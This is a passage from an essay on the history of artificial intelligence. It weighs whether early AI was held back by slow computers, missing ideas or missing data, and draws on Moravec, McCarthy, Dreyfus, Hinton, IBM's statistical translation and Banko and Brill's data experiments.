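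In theorem proving, faster machines would have achieved little without a way to narrow the search. Learned models now do this, but they could not have run on the computers of the 1970s. Speed alone therefore would not have overcome combinatorial explosion, though researchers may still have needed much faster machines.

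## The rival explanation from missing ideas

Learned models improved theorem proving in ways that faster search could not, which fits the view that early AI lacked ideas more than machines. John McCarthy was the most influential person to hold this view. Moravec remembered him joking that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a 1978 version in which McCarthy asked for 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and also the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

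### What McCarthy denied and what he granted

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, which is about a page long, McCarthy wrote that current ideas might be inadequate even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He was denying that computing power plus ordinary effort is sufficient, but cautiously, since he said only that there was "no guarantee".

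McCarthy was much bolder when he wrote that "present computers well enough programmed" could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. If that is true, AI didn't need better machines, and even the weakest version of Moravec's claim is false. McCarthy gave no argument for it. Moravec later answered in *Ripples and Puddles* that such a view can seem plausible for reasoning but is "preposterous for sensing", because human eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. At one megabyte a second, a 1 MIPS computer has time for only one instruction per byte, which is barely enough to fetch the byte from memory. McCarthy's "perhaps" suggests he knew vision was the harder case. The question is still open for reasoning, because nobody has written such a program or shown that it can't exist.

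McCarthy then conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power. He thereby accepted much of the claim that computing power determines how fast AI progresses. If more power is the quickest route, a shortage of it delays AI, even if a brilliant enough programmer could manage without it. The two men therefore disagreed less about history than about whether brute-force solutions were already known, as Moravec believed.

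McCarthy (2007) still held this view in *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, writing that the computers of 30 years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He argues that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as a person, its designers don't understand the intellectual mechanisms involved. By this rule, Deep Blue's victory is evidence of its designers' ignorance. The rule is reasonable for someone who wants to understand intelligence, but under it almost no success of fast machines could count in Moravec's favour.

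McCarthy wrote in a set of lecture slides that another thousandfold increase in speed, more hand-written axioms or bigger neural networks would not produce human-level AI, and that fundamental new ideas were most likely necessary. His dismissal of bigger neural networks looks weaker now that such networks have learned to write, program and prove theorems. But these networks also use ideas that nobody had published when he died in 2011.

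### Rockets and logic

Moravec answered the demand for new ideas by arguing that people get them by building things. At the end of his 1976 essay, he accused influential colleagues of "scientific snobbery" for wanting AI to resemble theoretical physics, with researchers first discovering laws of intelligence and then easily building the machines. He asked where space travel would be if Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets.

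In *AI will be simple*, McCarthy points out that Leibniz invented binary numbers but not propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which George Boole invented 150 years later. Boole did not invent predicate calculus, which adds "all" and "some". If AI takes 200 years, McCarthy says, the hardest part of the textbook to write will be explaining why nobody thought of it sooner. Leibniz had all the equipment he needed, so propositional calculus is a good example of a simple idea that came late for no material reason, but it doesn't tell us whether the ideas missing from AI were of that kind.

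In the 1998 exchange with Hanson and other commentators, Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, objected that an intelligent machine needs the right structure as well as speed. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse, whose brain is a thousand times smaller than a person's, could achieve human intelligence. He estimated that AI's computers had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. This supports the claim that size is necessary, which Duch had already granted. It doesn't show that size is enough, and Moravec's own 1976 essay mentions killer whales with brains seven times as large as ours.

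### The patience test

McCarthy's sharpest objection used Moravec's own figures. At 1,000 operations per picture and 160 seconds per operation, a PDP-10 should fully process a million-pixel picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. The newer KL10, which McCarthy took to be five times as fast, should take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time. McCarthy concluded that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, it "should be demonstrable".

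The test works because a slow computer gives the same answer as a fast one running the same program, only later. A 44-hour delay is too long for a vehicle on a road but acceptable for analysing a photograph. Somebody who knew how to make a computer recognise everything in a photograph could have demonstrated it by running the program over a weekend.

The PDP-10's small memory is a possible excuse, but for work on a single picture it was probably no more than a nuisance. Moravec had added that the 160 seconds applied only "if storage constraints permitted it". The memory held 9.4 million bits. A million-pixel picture with 64 shades of grey takes up 6 million bits, so the results of 1,000 operations would fill the memory about 640 times. But finding an edge requires only neighbouring pixels, so a program can work through a picture in strips and move the results to disk. The laboratory's disk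 channel carried 6.4 million bits a second, so saving the result of a 160-second operation would have taken about one second.

It would have mattered more if seeing depends on a large store of knowledge. By 1998 Moravec thought human intuition needs terabytes of knowledge. Reading one terabyte through that disk channel would have taken two weeks, even if the laboratory had had room to store it.

The better excuse is that nobody gets a program right the first time. Moravec complained that he needed tens of pictures to judge each change to his program. The complaint is in the 1978 version of his essay but not in the corresponding part of the 1976 version. He may have added it in response to McCarthy, though he doesn't say so. At McCarthy's rate, thirty pictures would take 55 days on the old machine and 11 on the KL10. These figures assume that Moravec had the computer to himself. He estimated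 that time-sharing left each user about a tenth of it, so testing one change on the KL10 would have taken nearly four months.

This explains well why nobody developed a brute-force vision program. But it also supports McCarthy's point, because a researcher who needs hundreds of trials to find out which operations to apply, and in what order, does not already know the solution.

Modern vision programs suggest another reply, which neither man made. These programs learn their operations from examples instead of using a thousand that somebody wrote by hand. A PDP-10 that took 160,000 seconds per picture would need about 5,000 years to process a million training pictures once each, not counting the work of adjusting the program, and no researcher could wait that long. I think this would be the strongest reply if Moravec could have used it, but his estimate assumed hand-coded operations, and in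 1998 he still expected more specialised methods than neural networks to work better for robots. He thought the brain relies on huge numbers of slow components because it has no fast ones.

### What made the Cart work

The Stanford Cart came close to being a test of whether a slow computer could succeed if given enough time, and it did succeed. *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance* (Moravec, 1981) reports that the Cart moved one metre every 10 to 15 minutes, stopping each time to take and process pictures, and that it completed several of its five-hour obstacle courses. Slow machines could therefore demonstrate a modest kind of vision once someone had a method.

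The method took years to find. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) describes an earlier program that tracked image features as the Cart rolled forward and tried to work out where the objects were and how the Cart had moved. It settled on a wrong answer 10 to 20% of the time. Even at the lower rate, only about one in eight 20-step runs would finish without an error.

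Around then Moravec was keeping some small lizards. Their eyes were on opposite sides of their heads, so they couldn't judge distance by comparing the views from both eyes. Before pouncing on a fly, a lizard would slowly sway its head from side to side. Moravec built a mechanism that slid the Cart's camera sideways in exact steps, giving the program several views from known positions. He wrote that this "broke the back of the problem".

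That is a clear case of a missing idea, and the idea needed no new computer. It did use computing time, because the extra views helped by being redundant and the program had to process all of them. Much of the delay had nothing to do with a lack of ideas or computing power. Moravec's predecessor Rod Schmidt spent 18 months building a television transmitter for the Cart, and Moravec spent another nine months trying to repair it and then rebuilding it. A commercial transmitter cost $4,000, ten times what the laboratory had ever spent on the Cart's hardware.

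By the time he finished his thesis, Moravec was calling for new methods as well as more computing power. He wrote that a robot servant or an automatic car would need "methods and processing power beyond those now existing".

### Dreyfus and the case against symbols

McCarthy thought that researchers lacked the right symbolic programs, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that symbolic programs were the wrong approach. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had hired him to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon. Brey (2001) recounts that Dreyfus decided they had shown how computers could solve specific problems but were completely on the wrong track in trying to simulate human intelligence.

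In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argues that an analysis of intelligence in the language of digital computers leaves out three human abilities: telling what is essential in a situation from what is accidental, tolerating ambiguity, and fringe consciousness, which a reviewer in The New York Review of Books explains as being dimly aware that some vague factor is relevant. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types. He thought programmers could handle only the two that don't depend on these abilities, and that progress on the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the brain.

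If Dreyfus was right, a faster computer would not have helped, because it would still have followed the wrong rules. The same reviewer notes that Dreyfus rejected the principle that more of the same can be expected to solve the problem. Moravec's claim that results follow as computing power arrives depends on something like that principle. Seymour Papert of MIT replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus kept treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that there was none. Papert's objection to the argument is fair, but it did not provide the missing algorithm.

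Moravec agreed with some of this. In 1998 he told Hanson that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" in trying to get full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". But he drew the opposite conclusion to Dreyfus, arguing that most thinking is unconscious and that the unconscious part is what takes so much computing power.

More computing power has largely answered Dreyfus's objection to hand-written rules, but it could not have done so without a different kind of program. In a joint article, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrast the symbolic school with a rival that tried to simulate networks of neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Programs of this second kind now handle ambiguity well. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, recalls that most people in AI in 1983 assumed that somebody would have to build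 the meanings of words into a machine. Language models instead develop their own way of representing what words mean as they learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text.

Dreyfus was largely right about symbolic AI and wrong about the hardware. Neural networks run on digital computers, which, as McCarthy often pointed out, can simulate any kind of machine. But the simulation takes a lot of computing power, which makes Moravec's argument relevant again.

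### When the ideas behind deep learning arrived

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers. Its main ideas appeared over almost fifty years.

| Idea | What it does | First published | In wide use from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Calculates how to adjust each connection in a network to reduce its error | 1970 | 1986 |
| Convolutional network | Applies the same small feature detectors all over a picture | 1980 | 2012 |
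| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | Preserves information over long sequences | 1997 | 2013 |
| Attention | Weighs the parts of the input by their relevance to each output | 2014 | 2016 |
| Transformer | Uses attention to process a whole sequence at once | 2017 | 2018 |

The last three were missing before 1990. The first two existed, and most AI researchers ignored them.

Backpropagation looks like one of McCarthy's simple ideas that arrived late. A program runs an example through a neural network, compares the output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error. The mathematics is the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz knew. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970, and Paul Werbos developed it for training models in his 1974 thesis. It became popular only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and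 Ronald Williams showed in 1986 what it could do in neural networks.

Weak computers can't explain much of that delay. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per connection for each example, so a network with 1,000 connections, trained on 1,000 examples for 100 rounds, needs 600 million operations. At 1 MIPS, that takes ten minutes if each operation takes one instruction, and under two hours if it takes ten. Anyone with an account on a PDP-10 could have tried it in 1974. A more likely reason is that neural networks were out of favour. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that certain simple networks could not perform some basic tasks, and many people took this as evidence against neural networks in general. Wright describes Hinton's approach as still outside the mainstream in 1983.

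But weak computers probably made the neglect last longer. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert predicted that networks trained by many small adjustments would fail at larger sizes. They were wrong, but showing this required training much larger networks, and nobody had a computer powerful enough to do it.

Convolutional networks were harder to try. Kunihiko Fukushima published the basic design in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train such a network to read handwritten postcodes. Training took about three days on a Sun workstation rated at about 10 MIPS. On the KA10 that Moravec used in 1974, it would have taken two or three months. Someone with sole use of the computer could have trained the network once, but not the dozens of times it takes to find a design that works.

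The LSTM came from analysing a failure in networks that process a sequence step by step. In these networks, the error signal that backpropagation sends back may shrink at each step. If it shrinks by a tenth each time, less than a thirty-thousandth is left after 100 steps, so the network learns almost nothing from events that far back. Sepp Hochreiter identified the problem in 1991, and in 1997 he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, which avoids it. Their work needed mathematics and small experiments more than fast machines. It also depended on other people having already taken up backpropagation, so the late arrival of backpropagation delayed later ideas too.

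Moravec's picture of discovery fits attention and the transformer much better. By 2014 researchers could train networks to translate by turning a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and producing the translation from that. These networks translated long sentences badly, so Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention, which let the network refer back to individual words. Without machines that could train a translation network, they would have had no such failure to fix. Three years later Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google designed the transformer, which dropped step-by-step processing altogether, partly to make better use of graphics processors, which are much faster when they can work on all the words at once.

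The wait between publication and wide use also shortened, from 16 years for backpropagation and 32 for convolutional networks to a year or two for attention and the transformer. Faster machines probably helped, because they let researchers test a new idea at full size within days. But the field had also become far larger and richer, which would have shortened the wait even without faster machines.

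The smaller of the two main models in the 2017 transformer paper took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. At one instruction per FLOP, a 1 MIPS machine would have needed about 100,000 years. Moravec's millionfold increase would have cut that to 38 days, and McCarthy's billionfold increase to 55 minutes. McCarthy was right that even a billion times the power came with no guarantee, because nobody in 1976 would have known to run that program. But researchers who could train a network of that size in an hour would have found out very quickly which of their ideas were bad. They would also have needed training data, and the 2017 model learned from about 4.5 million pairs of translated sentences.

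## The rival explanation from missing data

Almost certainly nobody in 1976 had millions of translated sentences that a computer could read. Many AI researchers thought this kind of shortage held the field back more than slow machines did. A program needs to know a great deal about the world. It can get that knowledge from facts and rules that people write down for it or learn it from examples, and early AI researchers had few of either.

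### Fields that seemed short of knowledge

Hanson's second objection was to Moravec's choice of evidence. Moravec's best cases of progress following computer speed were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they thought computers were too slow. They had chosen fields where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and they attributed slow progress there to the huge amount of knowledge that still had to be encoded. If they were right, Moravec had taken his evidence from the fields most likely to support him, and there was no particular reason to expect faster hardware to improve the others.

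Moravec answered that human intuition is mostly unconscious and needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", meaning both trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of knowledge. Hanson then asked whether Moravec accepted that his rule about hardware might not hold for acquiring those terabytes. Moravec never answered yes or no, but he said that perfecting bigger AI systems would take far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet managed, and he hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for it. He argued that a robot's makers have to solve the problem of getting information from the physical world, whereas a desktop program can rely on its user to do this.

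Moravec's 1998 paper supports a better reply, that a slow computer can't make much use of data. He wrote that the best vision programs at 1 MIPS were finely handcrafted. At 100 MIPS, he wrote, a program could weigh its input against many hypotheses, and it had so many adjustable numbers that learning from examples set them better than an overburdened programmer could. So the researchers who thought their fields lacked knowledge may also have had machines too weak to learn it.

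### Writing the knowledge down

Cyc is the best-known attempt to supply common sense by hand. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas. Its staff write everyday facts and rules in a logical language, for example that people stop buying things once they die. By 2017 they had put well over 1,000 person-years into it, and it held about 25 million statements. In a 1998 comment on Moravec's paper, Włodzisław Duch listed Cyc's task among the classical AI problems that he doubted speed and memory would solve.

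Cyc is a fairly good test because people can write down facts without a fast computer. Ordinary computers became thousands of times faster during the project, and the store of facts kept growing. Cyc found some commercial uses but never came close to the general common sense that Lenat wanted. A supporter of the missing-data explanation can reply that 25 million statements are still too few, much as Moravec could say that any machine of the 1980s was still too slow.

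Cost was a more basic problem. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) cites a project that encoded the knowledge in a chemistry textbook and reasoned with it very well, at $10,000 a page. The paper puts the web at a trillion pages. Encoding all of it at that price would cost $10 quadrillion, roughly what the world now produces in 90 years. Most web pages are easier than a chemistry textbook and many repeat each other, but even a thousandth of the price per page would bring the total to $10 trillion.

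### Speech and translation at IBM

The alternative was to let programs learn from records that people had already made, as IBM's speech recognition group did in the 1970s. Jelinek (2009), who took over the group in its first summer, recalls that IBM's managers had expected it to need linguists and temporarily transferred three to it. Only four people in the group knew anything about speech.

The group's method looks for the sequence of words *W* that is most probable given the recorded sound *A*. By Bayes' rule, this is the sequence with the highest value of

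P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*).

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, which a program can estimate from recordings with transcripts. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words, which a program can estimate by counting how often each word follows the two words before it in a large amount of ordinary text.

Counting word sequences doesn't require anyone to write a grammar, but it does require a great deal of text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences, and a text of a million words contains at most a million of them. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but many are good English that happens not to appear in that text.

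IBM later applied the same formula to translation, with a French sentence in place of the sound. Its program learned from more than a million pairs of sentences in the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French. It therefore relied heavily on work that parliament's translators had already done. According to Al-Onaizan (1999), the project matched and slightly exceeded the quality of commercial translation programs in the early 1990s. *whether something works*, an article on the history of the method, argues that human learning and labour ultimately made it work.

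IBM's researchers gave faster computers much of the credit. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested using statistics to translate in 1949. In *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, Brown and colleagues (1993) accept that people dropped the idea for philosophical and theoretical reasons, but add that on the computers of the time it was "surely doomed to computational starvation". By 1993 a well-equipped workstation had enough computing power. The basic idea had never been lost. Wilks (1993) quotes a 1956 article that asked how translation programs could use people's ability to guess the next word, and notes that the article contained virtually no experiments.

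A modern workstation would not have helped Weaver, because he had no parliamentary debates in machine-readable form. IBM needed both the computer and the text, so we can't tell from its success which had been scarcer. That success didn't persuade the field quickly either. Al-Onaizan found that the statistical approach was still very much a minority one in 1999, partly because few computational linguists knew the mathematics.

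### A thousand times more text

A cleaner experiment holds the learning methods fixed and changes only the amount of data. Banko and Brill ran one at Microsoft while trying to improve a grammar checker, and reported it in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). Their programs had to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". Training examples didn't have to be labeled by hand, because any well-edited text already contains the right word. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, science, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task before. They trained four standard learning methods on larger and larger parts of this collection and tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*.

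Accuracy kept rising up to a billion words, and each tenfold increase in text added roughly the same amount. Going from one million words to a billion cut the error rate from 3.8% to 1.2% for "then" and "than", and from 18% to 10% for "among" and "between".

Banko and Brill compared five methods in a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*. The worst method trained on about 20 million words did better than the best did on one million. The ranking also changed as the training data grew. A trivial method that looks only at the words on either side was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Researchers who compared methods on small collections could therefore easily choose the wrong one, much as Moravec couldn't find out which of his ideas worked because his computer was too slow.

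Small datasets also made collecting more data look pointless. When Banko and Brill plotted accuracy only for training sets of up to a million words, the curve seemed to be levelling off.

Some errors needed a better method rather than more text. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. They judged that more data might fix 57% of them, but that 42% came from contexts too ambiguous for the few clues the method used. In "It's like you're king of the hill", for instance, the neighbouring words don't settle whether the writer meant "you're" or "your".

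Computing power mattered less than data in this experiment, though one of the five methods could not run on more than 100 million words. If the simplest method takes 1,000 instructions per word, a 1 MIPS computer would get through a billion words in 12 days. Obtaining that much text in the 1970s would have been much harder. Typing it at 60 words a minute would take about 140 person-years, and the result would fill some 6,000 megabytes. A PDP-10's memory held about 1.2 megabytes.

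This excuse no longer held by 2000. Banko and Brill cite estimates of more than 500 billion words online, yet the average training collection used in papers at an annual workshop on very large text collections had not grown since 1995. By Moravec's figures, AI researchers' computers became about 30 times faster in those five years. Habit was part of the problem. Another part was the cost of labeling, because many language tasks need text in which someone has marked the parts of speech or the grammatical structure. Banko and Brill calculated that checking a part-of-speech label for each of a billion words would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million at $10 an hour.

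### How far data can replace ideas

Halevy and his co-authors, all at Google, drew a bolder conclusion from their experience, that simple models with a lot of data invariably beat elaborate models with less. In 2006 Google had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text, a million times as much as the Brown Corpus, the standard collection of American English from the 1960s. The web text was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but they thought its size more than made up for that. They also described a program that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the hole with material from other photographs. It worked badly with thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well with millions.

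"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" attributes the success of speech recognition and translation, ahead of apparently easier tasks such as labelling parts of speech, to the supply of examples. People transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, and leave behind a record of inputs and correct outputs. Almost nobody labels parts of speech except for research. This is good evidence for the data explanation, because the order in which tasks were solved followed the supply of examples more closely than the difficulty of the tasks.

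Halevy and colleagues' advice about methods, however, now looks mistaken. They recommended relying on counts of actual words and were sceptical of abstract representations, which they thought were hard to learn and likely to lose information. Modern language models learn abstract representations of words and do far better than tables of counts. Halevy and colleagues had allowed for better methods, writing that a trillion words could support a complete model of some tasks "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data".

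How much data early AI lacked depends on how well its programs could have learned, because a better method can need far less data. *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, reports that a neural network trained on 309 hours of speech had an error rate of 18.5%. The older statistical method reached 18.6% with 2,000 hours, so the network needed less than a sixth of the data for about the same result. Children do better still, since they learn to talk from perhaps 100 million words or fewer, about a ten-thousandth of Google's collection.

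### ImageNet and Hinton's list

In computer vision, the data came from one project, ImageNet. Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton collected 14 million pictures and labelled each with one of nearly 22,000 categories, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. In 2007, a few months into the work, a mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far". ImageNet became the basis of an annual competition, which a neural network now known as AlexNet won easily in 2012.

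In the lecture *Turing Award 2018 Final Nail in The Coffin*, Hinton recalls that standard vision systems had levelled off at about 25% error on ImageNet, while his students' network got 16%. He says ImageNet was finally a big enough database to show what neural networks could do. But the standard systems had the same pictures, so ImageNet alone was not enough to reach the lower error rate.

Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks through the decades when they were out of favour, and he has several times explained what went wrong. A course slide by Gao, in *A brief history of deep learning*, gives his best-known list:

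- The labelled data sets were thousands of times too small.
- The computers were millions of times too slow.
- Researchers set the networks' initial connection strengths badly.
- They used the wrong kind of non-linearity, the rule that turns a simulated neuron's input into its output.

The last two are missing ideas, and a programmer can implement either in a few lines of code. If the initial connection strengths are too small, the error signal fades on its way back through the layers, a problem much like the one the LSTM solved for sequences. A better non-linearity passes on an input above some level and otherwise outputs zero.

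Hinton gave only rough figures in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 course, where he said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets hundreds of times too small. He also described a 1995 bet by Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of a rival method, that nobody would be using big neural networks trained with backpropagation by 2005. Hinton thought such pessimism came from mistaking a practical limitation for a theoretical one.

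Hinton's emphasis has varied too. The summary of his talk *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings* blames the shortage of labelled data and the difficulty of adjusting the connections, and doesn't mention slow computers. In the Turing lecture he called the increase in computing power "the deciding factor", then immediately gave much of the credit to the people who collected the big databases. He has first-hand knowledge, but these are recollections by someone whose approach won, and he offered no calculation to support either set of figures.

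### Six days or 95 years

A calculation with modern rules of thumb shows how the two shortages fit together. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model costs about 6 FLOP for each token and each parameter, a parameter being one of the model's adjustable numbers. For a given amount of computation, the most efficient choice is about 20 tokens per parameter. A text of *D* tokens therefore suits a model with *D*/20 parameters, and training it costs

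6 × (*D*/20) × *D* = 0.3 *D*² FLOP.

The Brown Corpus has a million words, or about 1.3 million tokens. The last column below assumes a computer that performs a million operations a second (1 MIPS), roughly the speed of the machines used in early AI.

| Text | Tokens | Parameters | Training cost in FLOP | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown Corpus | 1.3 million | 65,000 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 6 days |
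| About eight times as much | 10 million | 500,000 | 3 × 10¹³ | 1 year |
| A large collection | 100 million | 5 million | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 95 years |
| Banko and Brill's collection | 1.3 billion | 65 million | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 16,000 years |

With only the Brown Corpus, data is the limit, because the computer finishes training in under a week and has no more text to learn from. The model would also be almost useless, since the corpus contains about 50,000 different words and 65,000 parameters allow barely more than one number for each. Training on 100 million tokens would take 95 years, so computing power is the limit there. For a researcher willing to wait a year, computing power becomes the limit at about 10 million tokens. Such a researcher in the 1970s could therefore have used several times more text than the Brown Corpus provided, but not a hundred times more.

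The computation required grows with the square of the amount of text, so a computer a million times faster can handle only a thousand times as much text in the same time. A researcher who had only the Brown Corpus could have made little use of Moravec's millionfold increase. Hinton's list fits the same arithmetic. If data sets were a thousand times too small, making good use of large enough ones would require computers a million times faster.

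These figures are only illustrations. In 2022, researchers derived the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter from models with at least 70 million parameters, about a thousand times as many as the smallest model here, and it may be quite wrong at such small sizes. Those models were also transformers, which did not exist before 2017. A researcher could also use more text without enlarging the model. Training the 65,000-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take 15 months, instead of 95 years for a model enlarged to match, though so small a model could learn only a little from the extra text.

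### Where the data came from

Missing data is a weaker rival to the compute explanation because the data depended on computers too. Collections like ImageNet needed cheap digital cameras, a network on which people shared their pictures, and disks to store them. A machine too slow to learn from a large collection was usually also too small to hold much of it, because memory and speed have grown together. Google also needed computing power to process its trillion words. In *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, Franz and Brants (2006) credit the company's data centres with letting them increase their training text tenfold three times over. Most n-gram models had previously used a few billion words at most.

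But most of these computers were outside AI laboratories. The falling prices that let AI researchers buy more machines instead of faster ones also put computers into millions of homes and offices, where people later wrote the text and uploaded the photographs that AI programs learned from. By the rule above, a laboratory with the 1,000 MIPS that a million dollars could buy in 1990 could have trained a model on about 250 million words in a year, but it would have had no web to take them from.

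Some of the data also depended on decisions that cheap hardware did not guarantee. Carnegie Mellon got the recordings for Sphinx II by rewarding thousands of volunteers with pizza and ice cream. Canada translates its parliamentary debates for political reasons. The photographs in ImageNet were already online when Li's colleagues were discouraging her from the project, and language researchers kept using a million words when billions were available. To that extent, the shortage of data is a separate explanation from the shortage of compute.

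The missing-data explanation overlaps most with compute starvation where a program can make its own examples. AlphaGo Zero needed no records of human games because it could play millions of games against itself, limited only by computing power. A robot can also collect its own examples, but the Stanford Cart was so slow that a five-hour run covered only about 30 viewpoints. Someone could have steered it by hand and recorded far more if the laboratory had had enough disk space for the pictures.

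## Old methods on new computers and new methods on old ones

Ideas, data and computing speed improved together for decades, so history alone can't separate their effects. Experiments can separate them better. Some researchers have run old methods on new machines, and others have limited new methods to the compute an old machine had.

### Backpropagation on a graphics card

*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment that came close to changing only the computer. It used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Researchers had competed on MNIST for more than a decade with increasingly elaborate methods, and the best published error rate was 0.39%. Cireşan and colleagues went back to plain networks, in which every neuron in one layer connects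 to every neuron in the next, and trained them with ordinary backpropagation. Their best network had an error rate of 0.35%.

They trained on a GTX 280, a graphics card for video games, which ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as the computer's main processor. The last column below gives their training times multiplied by 40.

| Connections | Error rate | Hours on the graphics card | Time on the main processor |
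|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.49% | 23 | 39 days |
| 3.3 million | 0.46% | 44 | 74 days |
| 6.7 million | 0.41% | 67 | 111 days |
| 12.1 million | 0.35% | 115 | 191 days |

A plain method did as well as the complicated ones, which matters more than the record itself, because 35 mistakes in 10,000 instead of 39 could easily be luck. Many researchers had thought that backpropagation didn't work in plain networks with many layers, because the error signal fades on its way back. Cireşan and colleagues found that such networks just needed more training, so a shortage of compute had looked like a flaw in the method. The team also kept an old type of non-linearity, so at least one of the missing ideas on Hinton's list was not essential for this task.

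The program also used a technique that dates from 2003, so this was not purely a 1980s method. Before each pass through the training images, it slightly rotated, stretched and distorted all of them, so the same image rarely appeared twice. Without this, a network with 12 million connections would probably have memorised the 60,000 originals. The technique is simple, and it lets a fast computer make up for a shortage of data.

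Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported reducing the error to 0.31% by combining several networks of the same kind. For handwritten digits, the conclusion about hardware seems right. Moravec could have used this example too, because each of the larger networks needed more than 10¹⁵ adjustments to its connections. At one instruction per adjustment, a 1 MIPS machine would take over 30 years to make them.

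### AlexNet's old and new parts

AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, is a less pure case. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe training a convolutional network with 60 million adjustable numbers on 1.2 million labelled photographs, which took five to six days on two graphics cards. Their winning entry failed to include the right label in its top five guesses for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network still had an error rate of only 18.2%.

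The convolutional design and backpropagation were old. Several other parts were new or recent:

- The better non-linearity on Hinton's list made learning six times as fast in a test on a smaller network.
- Dropout, which switches off half of the neurons in some layers at random during training, stopped the network from memorising its examples. It roughly doubled the number of training steps.
- Splitting the network between two graphics cards made room for more neurons, and took 1.2 percentage points off the error compared with a smaller network on one card.
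- Damping the output of neurons whose neighbours were very active took off another 1.2 points, and a change in how the network summarised neighbouring outputs took off 0.3.

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the last three effects on the 2010 competition images, where AlexNet's error was 17.0% and the best earlier method's was 25.7%. If effects like these can be added at all, the three account for 2.7 points of the 8.7-point difference, including 1.2 from using a second card. That total excludes dropout, which may have reduced the error more than all three.

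The new non-linearity shortened training much as a faster machine would have. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, estimates that training AlexNet took about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and that each of the two graphics cards was eight times as fast as a quad-core processor of the time. Together the cards therefore gave four doublings in speed, and the non-linearity gave about two and a half more. With neither, training would have taken about a year and a half instead of less than a week. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older non-linearity.

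The 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* repeats Hinton's point that the networks of the 1980s lacked data and computation, and calls the labelled photographs the essential missing ingredient. AlexNet is good evidence that the old design was sound, but it can't show which shortage mattered most, because its makers overcame all of them at once.

### A 1989 network with modern techniques

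In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 postcode reader, which has 9,760 adjustable numbers and learned from 7,291 small images. Karpathy's version trained in 90 seconds on a laptop's processor. The original took three days on a Sun workstation, about 3,000 times as long. The original images are lost, so he used shrunken MNIST digits. His network misread 82 of 2,007 test images, while the original misread 102.

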